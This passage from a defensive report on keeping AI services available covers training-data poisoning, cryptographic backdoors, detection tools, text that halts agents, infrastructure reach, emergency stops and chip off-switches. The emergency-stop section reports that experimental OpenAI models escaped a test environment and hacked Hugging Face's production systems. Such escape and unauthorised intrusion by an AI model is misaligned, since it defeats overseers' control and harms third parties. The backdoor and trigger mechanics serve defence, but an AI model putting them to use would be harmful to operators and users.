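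| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model here, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would be much harder for an attacker to publish than 250.

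In a smaller experiment, the team taught a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true in another small experiment on fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers taught a model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

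The study has limits. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the fine-tuning and safety training that a real assistant receives. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters.

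If the attack survives, the attacker can disrupt the model without any network access to its servers. Restarting the servers or moving users to the hypothetical service's second site won't help, because every server loads the same poisoned weights. But the model fails only on inputs that contain the trigger, so to cause an outage the attacker has to get the trigger into other people's requests, for example through a web page that the assistant often retrieves. If 2% of requests draw on that page, about 2% of answers fail.

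The worst case is a trigger that appears often in ordinary use, such as a common phrase or the current year. Once operators identify the trigger, they can filter the phrase out of incoming text or return to an older model that does not respond to it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Data poisoning resembles the XZ attack because the inputs are corrupted, so even an honest rebuild reproduces the backdoor. A dishonest company hired to train a model can instead leave the data clean and tamper with the training, which is closer to Thompson's trick.

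*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model and finds it accurate. But the firm holds a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The paper proves two main results about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

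The first applies when the bank can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. The firm can then add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. In outline, the altered model checks each input for a valid signature hidden in its digits. If it finds one, it gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. Without the private key, finding even one input on which the two models differ is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who sees a few of the firm's altered applications still cannot make new ones that trigger the backdoor. This is worse for a defender than a trigger phrase, because blocking one captured input does not stop the firm from using others.

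The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. It holds even when the bank has the complete model and all the training data. Some training methods start from a large set of random numbers. The firm replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then runs the training exactly as agreed. Telling the resulting model apart from one trained with truly random numbers would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. A program is "efficient" in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

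Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable. Their own summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is too broad, because the theorems don't establish how many real backdoors are undetectable. The second result covers an older method called random Fourier features and a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, but not the large language models behind chat assistants. It also requires control of the training process, which someone who publishes 250 web pages does not have. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of them.

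The theorems imply that if an operator gets its model from a party it doesn't trust, clean test results can't prove that the model has no backdoor.

The paper therefore looks at defences that don't depend on detecting a backdoor. The trainer could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program with honestly chosen random numbers. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who is also paying the trainer to design the method. The customer could train the model a little further to try to destroy the backdoor, but a signature-based backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can make bigger changes.

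### What detection methods have achieved

Researchers have had some success detecting backdoors and other hidden faults planted for research. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The exercise was probably easier than finding a backdoor with an unknown trigger phrase, because the fault was a general tendency that didn't depend on a trigger.

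In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a backdoor scanner for language models whose weights are available. Poisoned models tend to memorise the documents used to poison them, so the right prompt can make a model print fragments of those documents. The scanner tries these fragments as possible triggers and looks for unusual activity inside the model. The researchers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters and warned that it works best on backdoors that always produce the same response. It might do less well against a backdoor that makes a model produce random gibberish.

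These results do not conflict with the theorems, because nobody had designed the planted faults to be undetectable. They suggest that it is worth scanning a model downloaded from a public site, where a careless attacker is a realistic threat. They are also a reason for operators to ask for the weights and a record of the training data. An operator that rents access to someone else's model has neither and must rely on the developer's checks.

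### Text that makes a healthy model stop

Some inputs can interrupt a model that nobody has tampered with. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a test string that makes its Claude models refuse to answer, so that programmers can check how their applications handle a refusal. But the string is public, so an outsider who can place it in the model's input can interrupt the application.

According to the documentation, refusals will also continue until the application removes the refused message from the conversation. An assistant that summarises a shared mailbox could therefore stop working for the whole office because of one email. In a chat with a single user, only that user loses the service.

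Ordinary sentences can have a similar effect on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as browsing websites. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could halt an agent being used for harm. The study used four kinds of text, including a direct command to stop and a legal warning, on agents built from several current models. Each agent encountered the text on the second page it visited.

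Some agents stopped and others continued, depending largely on the underlying model. The researchers also ran 250 legitimate tasks and found that all four texts interfered with legitimate agents, which they considered a weakness in an emergency stop. A stranger who controls a web page may therefore be able to halt an operator's legitimate agent when it reads the page.

An application can remove a known test string before the text reaches the model, but it can't filter out every sentence that might make an agent stop. A more general remedy is to limit each refusal to the task that caused it. The application should set aside the email or page that triggered the refusal, tell a person, and continue with the rest of the work. If it retries with the same text, it will probably get the same refusal.

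## Limiting how much one access path can disable

An operator that has searched its networks, guarded its BMCs and schedulers, and checked its software for backdoors will probably still have missed an access path. The harm an intruder can do through that path depends on what it can reach, which the operator can limit without knowing which path it missed.

One access path can stop a whole AI service only if every machine that could answer users depends on something the path controls, and the intruder finishes before staff notice and intervene. If either condition is missing, the service may slow down or lose capacity, but part of it keeps running.

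### When one path reaches every server

The hypothetical service has 500 servers at each of two sites. To power them off through their BMCs, an intruder needs a network connection to the BMCs and a password they accept. The table shows how many servers an intruder could turn off with one stolen password.

| Stolen password works on | Intruder can connect to one site's BMCs | Intruder can connect to both sites' BMCs |
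|---|---|---|
| One BMC | 1 | 1 |
| All BMCs at that site | 500 | 500 |
| All BMCs at both sites | 500 | 1,000 |

One access path can stop everything only if it has a universal password and a connection to both sites. A small program sending ten power-off commands a second would then shut everything down in 100 seconds, too quickly for staff to react. The operator can prevent this by changing the passwords or by separating the two management networks. It should do both, because engineers under pressure sometimes reuse a password or join two networks with the intention of separating them later.

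If an operator has 500 servers at each of two sites, and each site's scheduler accepts different credentials, an intruder with administrator access to one scheduler can stop only that site's servers. If the operator later buys a tool that manages both schedulers, an intruder who takes over that tool can stop all 1,000 servers.

When a developer publishes a model's weights and thousands of people run copies on their own machines, no one access path reaches all the copies, because they have separate owners, passwords and power supplies. An intruder who wants to cause an outage would have to disable them one by one. The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot described a similar problem with stopping AI agents in *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an AFP report published by NDTV. He explained that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power, but if the agent had spread copies of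 itself as a computer worm, people would have to stop them "device by device by device".

That protection disappears if the copies share a source of commands. If most owners let their software automatically fetch new versions of the model from one website, whoever controls that website can damage every copy that updates.

### Viasat's modems, February 2022

The attack on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network in Europe, is a clear example of an intruder disabling widely scattered machines through one management route. It took place on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, and US and European officials blame Russia. The modems were in customers' homes and businesses but took commands from one management network.

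Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes the route:

1. The intruder exploited a misconfiguration in a VPN appliance to enter the trusted management part of the network.
2. From there, the intruder moved to the segment that staff used to operate the network.
3. The intruder sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at the same time. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' flash memory, which left them unable to join the network.

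Modems went offline gradually at first, then in large numbers across Europe over the 45 minutes from about 04:15 UTC. A factory reset could restore them, but Viasat often found it quicker to send new ones, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000.

CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, told a conference in 2023 that the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems. The path therefore had a reach of 33% to 41% of the modems. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that lost their connection could not reconnect.

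Viasat's two accounts differ in some details. Colaluca said the attackers had found a working VPN credential, and that the company still did not know how. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* adds that the attackers used a server that delivered software updates to the modems. In 2022, Viasat said it had no evidence that anyone had used its normal update process. The attackers may have used the update server in an unusual way, but the public accounts don't settle this. Aerospace America notes that Viasat, a Johns Hopkins University study and a researcher who examined one of the modems agree that the attackers came in through the VPN appliance.

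The damage stayed within one consumer partition of the network, which a separate company, Skylogic, ran for Viasat. Government and aviation customers whom Viasat managed directly kept their service. This suggests that putting parts of a network under separate control limits how much an attacker can disable, but the evidence is weak. Colaluca believed the attackers had particular targets in mind, so they may never have tried to reach the other customers.

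The attack also affected machines that Viasat did not manage. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Enercon said in a statement published by evwind.es that the turbines kept generating power in automatic mode and that grid operators could still control their output. Its staff could no longer reset a turbine remotely after a fault, so they had to travel to it.

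Many of the wind farms had no backup connection, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack*, though some regained contact through mobile networks. On 22 March, almost four weeks after the attack, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, as Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports.

The turbines kept working because they didn't need continuous instructions. An AI operator can likewise design its inference servers to keep answering with their current model and settings if they lose contact with the scheduler. This greatly reduces the harm an intruder can do by crashing the scheduler, but it doesn't help against one who can use the scheduler to order the servers to stop.

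### Shared dependencies and accidental outages

One change can disrupt many services by accident, even without an intruder. On 18 November 2025, a routine change disrupted much of Cloudflare's network, which relays and filters traffic for many websites. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the affected services.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, and the software that read it could accept at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed on machines throughout the network.

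Failures began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, more than three hours later, and everything was working by 17:06.

Cloudflare had been making the database change gradually, but this did not limit the damage because the database produced a new file every five minutes and the company sent each one to its whole network. At first some files were good and others bad, depending on which part of the database had produced them, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, and engineers initially suspected an attack. A gradual change therefore protects a service only if the operator also releases its output gradually.

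Cloudflare was also running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer one returned errors, while the older one stayed up but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites using the score to block automated visitors also blocked real people. Having two versions didn't prevent the fault because both read the same file.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces a December 2024 outage to a monitoring program that engineers had installed on all of the company's hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. The program made every machine send demanding requests to its cluster's control plane. In most of the large clusters, thousands of machines did this at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

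The inference servers could have kept running for a while without the control plane, but they relied on it to look up one another's addresses. They cached recent addresses, and as these expired over about 20 minutes, the services failed. All of OpenAI's services were down or badly degraded at times during the 4 hours and 22 minutes after 3:16 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the program that had overwhelmed it.

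Anyone with permission to install software on every cluster could do the same thing deliberately. OpenAI's engineers had tested the program on a smaller cluster, where it caused no trouble, and nothing stopped them from installing it everywhere within half an hour.

A company can also depend on a competitor's infrastructure. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages around the same time. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had agreed to rent all the capacity of one SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1. Anthropic attributed its outage to an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI reported a routing error of its own.

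According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), there is no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause. The timing alone is weak evidence for one, particularly as OpenAI described a separate fault. Some X users suggested that people who had lost access to Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. A business that keeps one AI provider as a backup for another should still ask whether the two rent the same data centers, and whether the backup could handle a sudden surge in users.

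### How much protection several layers give

Defence in depth is the usual way to stop an intruder from getting as far as the attackers did at Viasat. Suppose that an operator protects its schedulers with three layers: a VPN, a jump host and the scheduler's own login. Each fails to stop an intruder one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

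Layers are rarely independent. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several layers at once for the same reason. Engineers can include it with a simple calculation called the beta-factor model, one of three such models in a risk handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Let p be the chance that a layer fails, n the number of layers, and β (beta) the fraction of each layer's failures that come from a cause shared by all of them. The chance that every layer fails is then approximately

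P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The term βp is the chance that the shared cause occurs and defeats everything at once. The rest is the chance that each layer fails separately for its own reasons. With p = 0.1, n = 3 and β = 0.1:

P = 0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ = 0.01 + 0.000729 ≈ 0.0107

This is about eleven times the result for independent layers, and almost all of the risk comes from the tenth of each layer's failures that have a shared cause.

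Adding layers therefore soon stops helping. A fourth layer would reduce the result only from 0.0107 to 0.0101, and no number of layers can bring it below 0.01. If the operator instead keeps three layers and removes a shared cause, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01, the result falls to about 0.002, a far larger improvement than buying another security product would bring.

Three shared causes are especially common:

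- One identity provider. This is a service that checks people's logins on behalf of many other programs. If the VPN, the jump host and the scheduler all trust it, an intruder who takes it over can create an account that all three accept.
- One supplier. A contractor may have access to every layer for support work, or products with different names may contain the same code. Servers from two makers can share BMC firmware, for example.
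- One administrator's laptop. An intruder who controls it can wait for its owner to log in to each layer and then use the open sessions. One-time passcodes don't help much, because the administrator has already entered them.

No operator can know its β precisely. Nuclear engineers can estimate theirs from records of equipment failures, but comparable records for software are scarce. Intruders also look for shared weaknesses, so β is probably higher for attacks than for accidents. At β = 0.5, the three layers would fail together about one time in 20.

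The formula is still useful for comparing designs. An operator can list what each layer depends on and look for dependencies that all the layers share. Removing a shared dependency should come before adding another layer.

### Measures that reduce reach

Even good security layers sometimes fail, so the operator also needs to limit what an intruder can do after getting past them.

**Separate credentials for each site.** An administrator who works at both sites has two accounts, with different passwords and different second factors. Someone who steals one account can stop at most 500 servers. The accounts should not share an identity provider, because an intruder who controls the provider can use both. The drawbacks are mostly inconveniences, since administrators have to log in twice and the operator has twice as many accounts to close when someone leaves.

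The operator applies a change in stages, first to 10 servers, then to 100, then to the rest of one site, and finally to the other site, with a pause after each. Each pause has to be longer than a fault takes to appear. At OpenAI, stored addresses hid the problem for up to 20 minutes while the installation continued. The early stages should also include part of a large cluster, because the fault did not appear in OpenAI's smaller clusters. After the outage, OpenAI promised to introduce all infrastructure changes in stages.

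The same rule should cover model versions, prompts and automatically generated files. Releasing changes in stages delays urgent repairs, though. Cloudflare sent out its file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and an operator fixing a flaw that attackers are already exploiting may reasonably want to shorten the pauses between stages. Stages also offer little protection if the account that starts a change can switch them off.

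**Two-person approval for fleet-wide commands.** An administrator can restart a few servers alone, but a command that affects more than 50 needs a colleague's approval. If an intruder has a 2% chance each year of taking over each of the two administrators' accounts, and the two events are independent, the chance of taking over both is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If both administrators approve commands from a shared workstation, the chance is much closer to one in 50.

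The second person has to see how many machines the command will affect and what it will do to them. Otherwise, that person will start approving commands out of habit. As with the two-person rule for prompts and weights, requiring a second approval slows repairs, especially at night. Stopping the AI in an emergency needs its own rules about who must agree.

**An operator can limit how many servers one account can stop.** The limit has to count all the servers the account stops within a period, because an intruder can get around a per-command limit by sending 1,000 commands that each affect one server. A limit across all accounts is safer still. If the limit is 20 servers an hour and staff take two hours to notice and block an intruder, a service with 1,000 servers loses 40 of them, or 4%.

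A limit on how many modems could be changed per minute might have slowed the attack on Viasat's network. If most of the 40,000 to 45,000 disabled modems went offline during the worst 45 minutes, the attackers disabled somewhat fewer than 1,000 a minute. With a limit of 100 a minute, the same damage would have taken about seven hours, but a legitimate change to the whole network would have taken about 19 hours. The attackers had reached the management servers, so the limit would have worked only if a separate system enforced it.

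In the hypothetical service, the jump host could enforce the limit for BMC commands, and a proxy in front of each scheduler could enforce it for jobs. Neither should let the accounts it restricts change its settings.

**A second site under different control** has its own administrators, identity provider and, where possible, suppliers. One site runs each new model version a week later than the other, so a damaged version does not reach both at once. This measure protects against the widest range of causes of outages, including ones nobody has thought of.

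It is also the most expensive. If meeting demand takes 800 servers and either site must be able to do it alone, the operator needs 800 at each site, or 1,600 instead of 1,000, an increase of 60%. A second team of administrators also costs money, and the teams may set up their sites differently enough to cause mistakes when one has to help the other.

The table compares the measures, each used alone, in a case where an intruder steals the hypothetical service's most powerful administrator credential but cannot change the controls.

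| Measure | Servers the intruder can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | None |
| Separate credentials for each site | 500 | Twice as many accounts to manage |
| Changes in stages, with one-hour pauses | 10 in the first hour, if the intruder has to use the release system | Slower urgent fixes |
| Approval for more than 50 servers a day | 50 a day | Delays when no colleague is available |
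| Limit of 20 servers an hour | 20 in the first hour, 480 in a day | Restarting all the servers takes 50 hours |
| Second site under different control | 500 | Up to 60% more servers and a second team |

For most operators, separate credentials and an hourly limit are the best place to start. They cost much less than a second site, and they restrict how much an intruder can disable and how quickly. The hourly limit only delays an intruder, so it helps little unless someone is watching for unusual commands.

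### When extra layers make things worse

Every layer is also software with its own administrators, updates and flaws. A jump host is an attractive target because it connects to everything behind it. An approval system has to be able to send the commands it approves, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to send commands without anyone's approval.

Suppose that each layer in the earlier calculation also adds a 0.002 chance that an intruder can use a flaw in it to get past all the others.

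| Layers | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared | Shared failures plus flaws in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0221 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0167 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0181 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

With these invented numbers, three layers are best and a fourth makes the system slightly less safe. The best number of layers depends on the figures, but whenever layers share a cause of failure and add flaws of their own, adding more eventually makes the system less safe.

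Layers can also obstruct the people they are meant to protect. If administrators have to pass through three systems that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three will be working about 99.7% of the time. The administrators will then be locked out for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for a single system.

Cloudflare's outage supports this objection. The file that crashed its network belonged to a security feature. Another security feature, which checks that visitors are human, protected the login page of the dashboard where customers manage their settings. When that check failed, most customers could not log in, including some who may have wanted to route their traffic around Cloudflare.

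People who are locked out find other ways in, so a defence that breaks too often may create the kind of forgotten path it was meant to prevent. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, including whether anyone had set up new services, tunnels or supplier accounts "just for now" and whether the company planned to remove them.

The objection is strongest against measures that add software, such as approval systems and proxies. It is weaker against separate passwords, separate networks and the removal of unneeded permissions, which reduce reach mostly by removing connections. An operator should reduce reach as far as it can by removing connections before buying anything new. If it does add a layer, it should count that layer's administrator login as another access path, assign it an owner and measure its reach.

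## Providing an emergency stop without adding a new weakness

An operator that has limited the reach of every other access path still needs one that can stop the whole service. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company responding to such an incident cannot keep to the limit of 20 servers an hour suggested earlier for ordinary commands.

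An emergency stop has to bypass some of the controls that keep intruders out, and anyone who seizes it can disable everything at once. Extra checks protect the stop from intruders but slow down the people who need it. An operator can't remove this conflict, but it can decide whether it would rather risk a wrongful stop or a delayed one, and it can make a wrongful stop easy to undo.

### How an emergency stop differs from a backdoor

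A backdoor and an emergency stop can send exactly the same command. The differences lie in how the operator manages them:

- Documentation: staff know that the stop exists, what it halts and how to undo it. They can count it when they measure reach, and think of it when they investigate an outage.
- Authentication: the stop checks who is giving the order. An obscure web address that nobody else is supposed to know does not count as a check.
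- Logging: every use and every failed attempt goes into a record that the key holders cannot alter.
- Testing: staff use the stop in regular drills, so they find out that it has broken before they need it.
- Named holders: a written list shows who can use the stop, and the operator removes people from it when they leave.

Suppose an engineer writes a script to power off every server in an emergency. Nobody else knows about the script, and it will still work after she resigns. Although she means well, it is as dangerous to the operator as a backdoor that a stranger planted.

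### What the stop should do

The harm from a wrongful stop depends mostly on what the stop does to the machines. An emergency stop should never delete weights or rewrite firmware, because an intruder who took control of it could then cause lasting damage. The actions below are all reversible.

| Action | What it halts | How the operator undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | Answers to users | Accept requests again, which takes seconds |
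| Withdraw the model's tools and outside credentials | An AI agent's actions on other systems | Restore the credentials |
| End all jobs | Work already in progress | Restart the jobs and load the model |
| Cut the servers' power | Everything on them, including programs that ignore the scheduler | Start the servers, then the jobs |

Staff should be able to use each action separately. If a chat assistant is giving out private data, refusing new requests may be enough. If an agent is attacking another company, staff also have to withdraw its tools and end its jobs. None of the four actions stops a program that the agent has already started on somebody else's computer.

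The stop also needs its own route to the servers, separate from the control plane. Otherwise, an overload like the one in OpenAI's 2024 outage could block it. The operator should also keep the stop's keys and settings on machines that the model cannot command. This matters most where AI agents help administer the servers.

Each site of the hypothetical service can have its own stop with its own keys. An intruder who steals the keys to one stop can then disable only 500 servers, while staff can shut down the whole service by using both stops. The drawback is that a full shutdown requires both stops to work, so if each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, it is available about 98% of the time.

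After an intruder triggers the emergency stop, staff will want to restart quickly, but the intruder may stop the service again. The restart procedure should begin with replacing the keys that authorize a stop. After a genuine emergency, someone also has to confirm that the cause is gone.

### When the permission service breaks

An operator can send a stop command to every server, but a server that has lost its connection will miss it. Alternatively, every server can send a request at short intervals to a permission service, a central program that determines whether the server may continue. The operator stops the AI by setting the permission service to deny these requests.

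The operator then has to decide whether servers that get no answer should stop (*fail closed*) or keep running (*fail open*).

Suppose the permission service works 99.95% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so it is down for 0.0005 × 8,760 = 4.38 hours a year. If the servers fail closed, the AI service is also down for that time. If they fail open, users notice nothing, but the operator has no working stop during those hours.

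A short calculation helps to choose between them. Let u be the share of time for which the permission service is down, D the cost of one hour's outage, n the number of emergencies a year, and H the extra harm an emergency does if the stop fails. The expected yearly costs are:

fail-closed: 8,760 × u × D

fail-open: u × n × H

Since u appears in both, it cancels out. Failing closed is cheaper when

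H > 8,760 × D ÷ n

A more reliable permission service reduces the costs of both failing open and failing closed, but does not change which is lower. With one emergency a year, failing closed costs less only if an emergency without a stop would do more harm than a year-long outage, which would cost $87.6 million at $10,000 an hour. With one emergency every ten years, the harm would have to exceed $876 million.

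A chat assistant that gives wrong answers is unlikely to do much harm before staff find another way to turn it off, but an agent that can break into other companies' systems might do a lot of harm in that time. The two could reasonably have different settings, even when the same operator runs both.

The formula assumes that emergencies happen at random times, which makes both designs look better than they are when someone is attacking. If the servers fail open, a person who wants a dangerous model to keep running can crash the permission service before operators try to stop it. If the servers fail closed, anyone who can flood the permission service with requests can disable the AI without a password. The permission service is then a single point of failure, unless each site has its own.

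*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a working example, OpenAI's Control Room, which is a central fail-closed service that authorises the company's research jobs. OpenAI says a model stops producing output at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop its job.

A grace period reduces the downtime caused by failing closed. Suppose each server asks for permission once a minute. It stops at once if refused, but if it gets no answer, it continues for ten minutes after its last permission. Failures of the permission service that last less than about nine minutes then cause no downtime. If the yearly 4.4 hours were split into about 50 failures of five minutes each, users would notice none of them. A single 4.4-hour failure would still take the AI service down for more than four hours.

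In exchange, someone who blocks the permission service during an emergency can delay the stop by up to ten minutes. The grace period also gives the operator a crude backup. If the normal stop does not respond, staff can unplug the permission service, and every server will stop within ten minutes.

### How many people should hold the keys

If one person holds the only key, the operator depends on that person being reachable and on nobody stealing the key. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being unavailable when needed and a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning an intruder can use their key. The table compares four rules, assuming the holders are independent.

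| Who has to agree | Chance that staff cannot stop the service | Chance that an intruder can |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Under the two-of-three rule, staff cannot act if exactly two holders are unavailable or if all three are. With p = 0.01, the chance is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

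The same sum gives the chance that an intruder has at least two keys. The two-of-three rule is the only one in the table that improves on a single holder in both columns.

The holders are unlikely to be fully independent, since they may use the same identity provider or attend the same company dinner. If a tenth of each holder's failures have a shared cause, the beta-factor formula, adapted to this rule, gives a failure probability of about 0.12%. This is four times the figure for independent holders but still much lower than 1%.

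The 1% figure for availability is a bigger problem. It assumes that each holder is out of reach for less than four days a year in total, which is less time than people spend asleep. If each of three holders is unreachable for a random third of the time, the two-of-three rule fails 26% of the time. The operator should therefore assign the keys to duty posts that always have someone awake, and record who is on shift.

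Even with good cover, finding a second person takes time. One solution is to let any key holder pause the service alone for 15 minutes, once a day, and to require a second holder for anything longer. During the pause, the service should only refuse requests and withdraw the model's tools, so that it can resume cleanly. This gives the first holder 15 minutes to reach a colleague in an emergency. An intruder with one stolen key could cause a 15-minute outage, but using the key would reveal the theft.

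### An off-switch built into the chip

All these designs assume that the operator still controls its machines. They do not help if someone steals the chips or smuggles them abroad. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a *hardware off-switch* for that case, made of thousands of small circuits called security blocks spread across each chip. It works as follows:

1. A block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser.
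2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

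Each licence matches one nonce, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The chip holds no secret key for an attacker to extract. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100. To unlock a stolen chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

The chip stops when licences stop arriving. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. But it also means that anything that interrupts the supply of licences will eventually shut down a lawful owner's chip. The table lists the main ways this could happen, Petrie's remedies, and the problems that remain.

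| What goes wrong | Effect on lawful owners | Proposed remedy | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker destroys every copy of the signing keys | The chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places, guarded hardware for the keys | Every backup is another copy to steal |
| The chips lose contact with the authoriser | They stop until new licences arrive | Licences that last for days, satellite links, storage devices carried by hand | Longer licences delay a genuine shutdown |
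| The blocks have a fault | Legitimate chips stop working | The methods chip makers already use for other circuits | A design fault could affect every chip |
| Someone tampers with the design or manufacture | An outsider may be able to misuse the blocks | Audits of the design, microscopic inspection of sample chips | A sample can miss a few altered chips |

Theft of the keys has the opposite effect, because the thief can issue unlimited licences and nobody can turn the chips off. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign and giving each batch of chips its own key. Separate keys also limit the damage if someone destroys one of them. But if every party has to sign, any one of them can shut down the chips by refusing. Requiring signatures from any two of three parties would reduce both that risk and the risk of theft.

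Long licences are also a weaker remedy because the usage allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on. If a storm cuts both the power and the network at one site, none of the chips there will work when the power returns until new licences arrive, even if they had several days of allowance left. An intruder could cause the same outage by restarting the servers through their BMCs and then blocking the network.

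Restarting a large service would also require many signatures. If the hypothetical service's 1,000 servers have eight GPUs each, and each GPU has 1,000 blocks, a full restart requires eight million signed licences. An authoriser that signs 1,000 a second would take more than two hours, unless the designers let one signature cover many blocks.

Using many blocks hinders thieves but also creates a risk for owners. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to work when it should, about 1% of chips will have at least one faulty block. Petrie notes that a fault in any one part of the chip would make the whole computation faulty. Chip makers can find and work around defective circuits, but the blocks would still need an extremely low failure rate.

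No operator has to plan for this yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes Petrie's design as still needing research and development, and cites an earlier assessment that no working prototypes exist. Ansari also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. The main alternative puts the checks in one guarded processor beside the AI chip. Ansari finds that easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure.

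Petrie's switch would also make a poor emergency stop for an operator, because a chip with a three-day licence could keep running for up to three days after the authoriser decided to halt it.

### Should anyone outside the company hold the switch?

Petrie does not specify who would sign the licences, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities. An operator would then depend on keys it does not hold.

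Nvidia opposes any such arrangement. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argues that they create single points of failure, contrary to the principle of defence in depth. It compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia also points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a wrongful shutdown could affect more than AI services.

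Petrie's design partly addresses this objection because it uses thousands of blocks, and no single circuit on the chip controls the rest. The blocks still depend on the same signing keys, though, and a quorum reduces that risk without removing it. Nvidia is also right that a hardware flaw is hard to repair after sale. Juniper's replaced constant shows that an attacker can take over a weakness that someone else built in.

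Nvidia's main historical example, the Clipper chip, is less convincing. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls in a way the authorities could decrypt. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. With each call, the chip sent an extra field containing the call's encryption key in a form that only someone with both halves could read. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if this field passed a check.

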